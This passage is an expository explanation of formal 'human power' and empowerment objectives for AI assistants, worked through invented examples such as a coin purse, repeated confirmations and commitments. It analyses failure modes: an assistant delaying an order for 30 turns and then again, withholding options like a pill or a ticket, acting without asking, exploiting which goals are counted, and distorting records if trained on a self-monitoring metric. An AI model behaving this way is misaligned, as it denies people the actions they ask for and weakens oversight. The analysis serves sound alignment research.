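where s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance and γ is a discount factor below 1. If the world reaches a final state without satisfying the goal, C is 0. A goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps therefore has a capability of γ³. To calculate the average, the assistant combines a model of how the person would act if they had this goal with the policy it will really follow itself.

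Individual power, I, adds up these capabilities over all the person's possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of axioms, several of which affect spending. A goal that already holds has a capability of 1, and any other goal has less. All goals count equally, whatever they are about. Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing. If two parts of someone's life don't interact, the person's total power is the sum of the power in each, which is why the formula contains a logarithm.

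Another axiom favors reliable choices and requires ζ to be greater than 1. With the paper's recommended value of ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome always shows which action the person took.

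Without discounting, a person who can have any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. Someone choosing among eight desserts has 3 bits. Once they have eaten one and can't have another, one goal has a capability of 1 and the other seven have 0, so the sum is 1 and their power is 0 bits. Eating the dessert they wanted adds nothing to the sum, because its capability was already 1 while they were choosing.

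### The purse with shelves as goals

The published formula can be applied to the purse of ten coins, though the purse and the sums below are invented for illustration. Suppose each of the 286 possible shelves is a goal. Without discounting, a meal lowers the score by 0.38 bits, the same as when the score only counted outcomes.

Discounting makes the loss smaller. If γ is 0.9, ζ is 2 and the person buys one good per step, a shelf with j goods adds 0.81ʲ to the sum. The 66 shelves that a meal puts out of reach all hold ten goods, so each adds only about 0.12. The sum falls from 67.2 to 59.2, so the person loses 0.18 bits.

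So far, none of the person's goals involves eating. Suppose we add "having eaten" as a goal. It adds 0.81 to the sum before the meal, when it is one step away, and 1 afterwards. Eating therefore raises the sum by 0.19 through this goal but lowers it by 8.02 through the shelves. For the meal to raise the score, "having eaten" would need more than about 42 times the weight of a single shelf.

The required weight rises quickly with patience. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests that an assistant could average over its beliefs about a person's goals instead of counting all goals equally. Following that suggestion, the last column of the table expresses the weight as a probability, assuming that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the 286 shelves.

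| Discount factor per step | Loss from a meal if only shelves are goals | Weight "having eaten" needs, in shelves | Probability that this is the person's goal must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.06 bits | 2 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 bits | 42 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 0.27 bits | 243 | 46% |
| 0.99 | 0.36 bits | 2,713 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.38 bits | No weight is enough | No probability is enough |

Heitzig and Potham use 0.99 in their worked examples. At that value, a meal would raise the person's score only if the assistant were at least 90% sure that they wanted to eat. A patient person gains very little by attaining a goal now rather than later.

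Under the axiom that all goals count alike, a designer couldn't give "having eaten" extra weight, but they could list several goals that the same meal satisfies, such as no longer being hungry or having the energy for a walk. With γ at 0.9, 43 such goals would be enough. Listing 43 different dishes as goals wouldn't help, because one meal would satisfy only one of them.

### Narrow goals and broad ones

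Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state as a goal, to avoid having to choose a list of goals. This makes the loss larger in the purse example. Suppose the state records what is on the shelf and whether the person has eaten. Before the meal, the person can reach 506 states, 286 in which they haven't eaten and 220 in which they have. Afterwards they can reach only the 220. Without discounting, the loss is 1.20 bits, about three times the original 0.38. The meal rules out 286 goals of owning particular goods without having eaten, which few people would ever want.

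Broad goals have the opposite effect. Suppose the person has only five possible goals: to own a cup, own a candle, own a book, own nothing or have eaten. With γ at 0.9 and ζ at 2, the sum is 1 + 4 × 0.81 = 4.24 before the meal and 2 + 3 × 0.81 = 4.43 afterwards. The meal therefore raises power by 0.06 bits if the person starts with at least two coins, because the formula treats each goal separately and one coin is enough for any of them. Spending the last coin on a meal still lowers power by 1.08 bits.

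In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) model how money makes goals attainable. Their model world has N features, each with two possible values. A different agent controls each feature and sets it by coin toss, unless someone pays that agent one unit of money to choose a particular value. A goal may specify values for any number of features. A person with m units whose goal specifies k features is certain to attain it if m is at least k, and otherwise attains it with probability 2^(m − k).

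The model was used to study how to divide money between two people, but it can also show how much power a person would lose by buying a meal. The table assumes ten features, ζ = 2 and no discounting.

| Coins before the meal | Loss when every shelf is a goal | Loss in the model with ten features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 7 | 0.51 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 5 | 0.68 bits | 0.59 bits |
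| 3 | 1.00 bits | 1.26 bits |
| 1 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |

In this model, a person with ten coins loses almost no power by buying a meal, because only one of the 1,023 possible goals needs all ten coins, and nine still give an even chance of attaining it. A person with more than ten coins loses none. The limit on what goals cost thus protects people who can easily afford them, but a person with three coins or fewer loses at least as much power as before.

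Losing options can raise the measured power of someone who often chooses badly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* considers a person who picks the option they want from k options with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose. With β at 2, they get what they want 60% of the time from six options but only 28% of the time from twenty. Their power is 1.09 bits with six options and 0.65 bits with twenty, so an assistant maximizing it would offer them about six, while one maximizing ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible.

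### Confirming an order

The calculation of C includes the assistant's policy. If a person needs the assistant's help to attain a goal, and the assistant never gives it, their capability for that goal is 0. The assistant therefore can't justify repeatedly locking a woodpile by assuming each time that it will stop interfering afterwards. Including the policy is a stronger fix than discounting because it gives the assistant a reason to do what people ask.

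The confirmation example at the woodpile relied on this repair. A robot that requires k matching orders from a person who makes a mistake with probability ε gives them a capability of

C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ[1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ])

for each of two tasks. The numerator is the discounted chance that all k orders are right. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the orders disagree, in which case the person starts again. With γ at 0.99 and mistakes 10% of the time, the best number of orders is two, as before. The 2025 paper gave three because its formula didn't discount the final, successful round.

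The best number of orders rises and then falls as mistakes become more common.

| Chance of a mistake | Best number of orders | Capability for each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.93 |
| 48% | 2 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 |

At 50%, an order says nothing about what the person wants, and repeating it only wastes time.

This result assumes that the robot cares only about the person's present power and that it has bound itself to act once it has enough matching orders. Without these assumptions, the robot has another reason to wait.

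### The temptation to delay

When the robot carries out an irreversible order, the person can no longer change their mind. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* notes that a delay lets them keep the power to decide for longer. It adds that the robot will eventually obey, since otherwise the person couldn't have attained the goal in the first place. The 2025 paper says, without proving it, that a robot that values the person's later power will ask for more confirmations.

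An invented example shows how long such a delay could be. A person wants one of two tasks done, makes no mistakes and can change which one they ask for until the assistant acts. Afterwards they have no choices and stay at 0 bits. In a simple case of the paper's long-term score, each turn at I bits adds a penalty of 2^(−I), and the assistant tries to keep the discounted total low. A turn at 1 bit therefore adds half the penalty of a turn at 0 bits.

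When the person and the assistant both have a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan is to make the person wait 30 turns. The person's power is only 0.13 bits at first, because both goals are so far away, and it rises to 0.97 bits just before the assistant acts. A longer wait would lower their capability too much to be worthwhile. Using the assistant's real policy therefore limits the delay but doesn't remove it, even though the assistant could act immediately.

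On the thirtieth turn, the assistant has a reason to delay again. Under the paper's formula, it chooses an action by comparing the states that could follow, so the power the person had while waiting no longer counts in favor of obeying. Carrying out the order leaves the person at 0 bits, whereas another 30-turn wait gives them some power for 30 more turns.

A last turn wouldn't solve the problem. Once the person has ordered one of the two tasks, the assistant can do either. Whichever it does, one of the person's two possible goals is met and the other is out of reach, so the person scores 0 bits and the assistant has no reason to prefer the task they ordered. The argument that it must eventually obey applies only when it chooses its policy in advance, before the order is given.

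### Why an assistant would bind itself

A binding commitment removes the temptation by ruling out further delay. Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant that maximizes their score would choose to make commitments for a different reason, because a person who knows how the assistant will respond can plan better and so attain more goals.

The proof covers one perfectly rational person whose goals don't depend on whether the assistant commits itself. The person thinks the assistant might do anything it hasn't ruled out. If the assistant can bind itself at the start to any fixed policy, committing to the one with the highest long-term score is optimal, and usually strictly better than not committing. An assistant that maximizes ordinary empowerment would not have this reason to commit, because its score doesn't depend on the person's beliefs.

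The 2025 paper illustrates this with two buttons and two tasks. If the assistant promises to do a different task for each button, a rational person can get whichever task they want and has 1 bit of power. If it does one of the tasks without asking, they have 0 bits. If it plans a response to each button but keeps the plan secret, the person can only press one at random. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit.

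The promise is less useful to someone who sometimes presses the wrong button. If they press the right one with probability p, their power is log₂(2p²), which is above 0 only if p is greater than about 71%. If the person is less reliable than that, the assistant scores higher by doing one of the tasks without asking, even though this takes away their choice.

The proof also assumes that the assistant would follow the plan that is best at the start, even without a commitment. In the example with the 30-turn wait, it would not, because it would later prefer to postpone the task again. A commitment to act on turn 30 would hold it to the original plan, but the person would still wait 30 turns unless the assistant cared less about the person's later power or had agreed to obey sooner.

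An assistant may also refuse to provide an option that it expects someone to use. In another model from the 2025 paper, the assistant can give a person a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. The person's power is equivalent to having 100 goals they are certain to attain while awake, but only one in a coma. With a discount factor of 0.99 for later power, the assistant provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step.

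Caution about such a pill is sensible, but the calculation has no separate term for harm. It depends on how many goals the person could still attain after taking the pill. By the same reasoning, an assistant could be reluctant to give someone a ticket for a voyage that would cost all their savings, particularly if it expects them to go.

### What has a proof and what is a hypothesis

The formula for individual power follows from the axioms once the capabilities are given. The axioms allow several forms for capability, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest. They prove their results on menu size, confirmation, commitment, and when a robot lets people pause it for small invented situations. They make other predictions without formal analysis, including that an assistant would follow social norms and be careful about giving people the means to harm themselves or others.

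Their claim that an assistant would manage resources "fairly and sustainably" is also a hypothesis. The 2025 paper supports the claim about fairness with calculations about dividing a resource between two people. Neither paper models a resource that shrinks with use and grows back, so the claim about sustainability has no comparable support.

The long-term score gives some reason to expect sustainable use. It penalizes low power more heavily than it rewards high power, so an assistant would avoid using up a forest now if that left people with few options later. But for a person with no income, the same calculation discourages spending a coin on a meal, because every later turn would start with one coin fewer. When a resource grows back, the assistant can let people use the amount that regrows without lowering their later power, as with the full purse that gains a coin every evening.

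Heitzig and Potham also suggest using power as a limit on an assistant that serves people's current wishes. The assistant could take an action only if people's long-term power stayed at least as high as its present level would imply. It could buy lunch for someone whose income was raising their power fast enough. If the person had ten coins and no income, and the goals were shelves, it could not buy even the first meal.

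The only experiment in the two papers takes place in a small grid world, where a locked door separates a simulated person from some of the cells. The robot counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way, without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach. Opening the door increased the number of cells the person could reach and used up nothing they might have needed, so the experiment didn't test spending.

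### What behavior reveals about a goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this kind of power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the number of bits an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If a person is equally likely to want any of four dinners and always gets the one they want, an observer who sees which dinner they get learns 2 bits about their goal.

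The researchers prove a chain of bounds:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment.

The floor is a number of bits that rises with individual power. If people usually attain the goal they pursue, an observer can usually guess the goal from the outcome, so behavior must reveal at least that many bits about the goal. The second bound holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The third quantity is a form of effective empowerment, so it can't exceed potential empowerment, the last quantity in the chain.

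None of these bounds holds in reverse. In the earlier example with seven irrelevant switches, the person with 9 bits of empowerment can attain none of their four goals, and their behavior reveals nothing about which goal they have. Even if they used the switches to signal their goal, distinguishing among four goals would take only 2 bits.

Goal revelation can also be high when people can't attain their goals. Suppose a shop sells cups and candles, and it fills 90% of orders and sends nothing for the rest. If filled orders contain what the customer ordered, the customer's capability for either goal is 0.9 and their behavior reveals 0.9 bits about which goal they have. If the shop swaps the two goods, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but customers who keep ordering in the same way never get what they want, so their capability for either goal is 0. An assistant that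 maximized revelation would rate the two shops equally.

Using an option can still lower every quantity in the chain. Before dinner, each quantity can be 2 bits for a person with four equally likely choices. After dinner, if they have nothing left to choose, each is 0. The finished dinner also adds nothing to this version of the measure, because the proof of the lower bound excludes goals that are already met at the start.

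### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had 50 states, and in each state a person could choose among eight actions that led by chance to one of five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve their goal.

Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, of which behavior revealed 0.497. The floor guaranteed 0.274 bits. The same state ranked highest on both empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two independent random picks among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. The state with the highest floor ranked on average at the 96th percentile for revelation, so the difference was often small when the two disagreed.

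These environments make the measures more likely to agree, because they contain no irrelevant switches and no swapped goods. They also last only one step, so an assistant can't save anything for later. They show that the measures can lead to different choices of state even in simple conditions, but not how often those choices would keep a person from spending.

The researchers don't recommend any of the three measures as a safe objective on its own. They note that a robot maximizing capability could exploit the choice of which goals to count. In the purse example, that choice can turn a loss of 1.20 bits from a meal into a small gain.

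They also derive a measure from records of what people wanted and what they got. Let P be the share of occasions on which people attained the goal they were pursuing, and q the share expected if outcomes had nothing to do with their goals. Goal revelation is then at least

P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

Suppose people want one of four dinners each evening and always get one of the four, so q is 0.25. If they get the one they want 90% of the time, the formula gives 1.37 bits. If an assistant starts substituting cheaper dinners and the share falls to 70%, the result drops to 0.64 bits. The formula therefore credits the assistant for dinners that people wanted and ate, but not for dinners they could have had and never got.

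Interpreting the number requires P, because the number also rises when people get what they want less often than chance would predict. For example, it would be 0.42 bits if they never got the right dinner. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the formula to monitor assistants already in use. They advise against training on it, because rewarding an assistant for a measurement of its own behavior gives it an incentive to distort the records.
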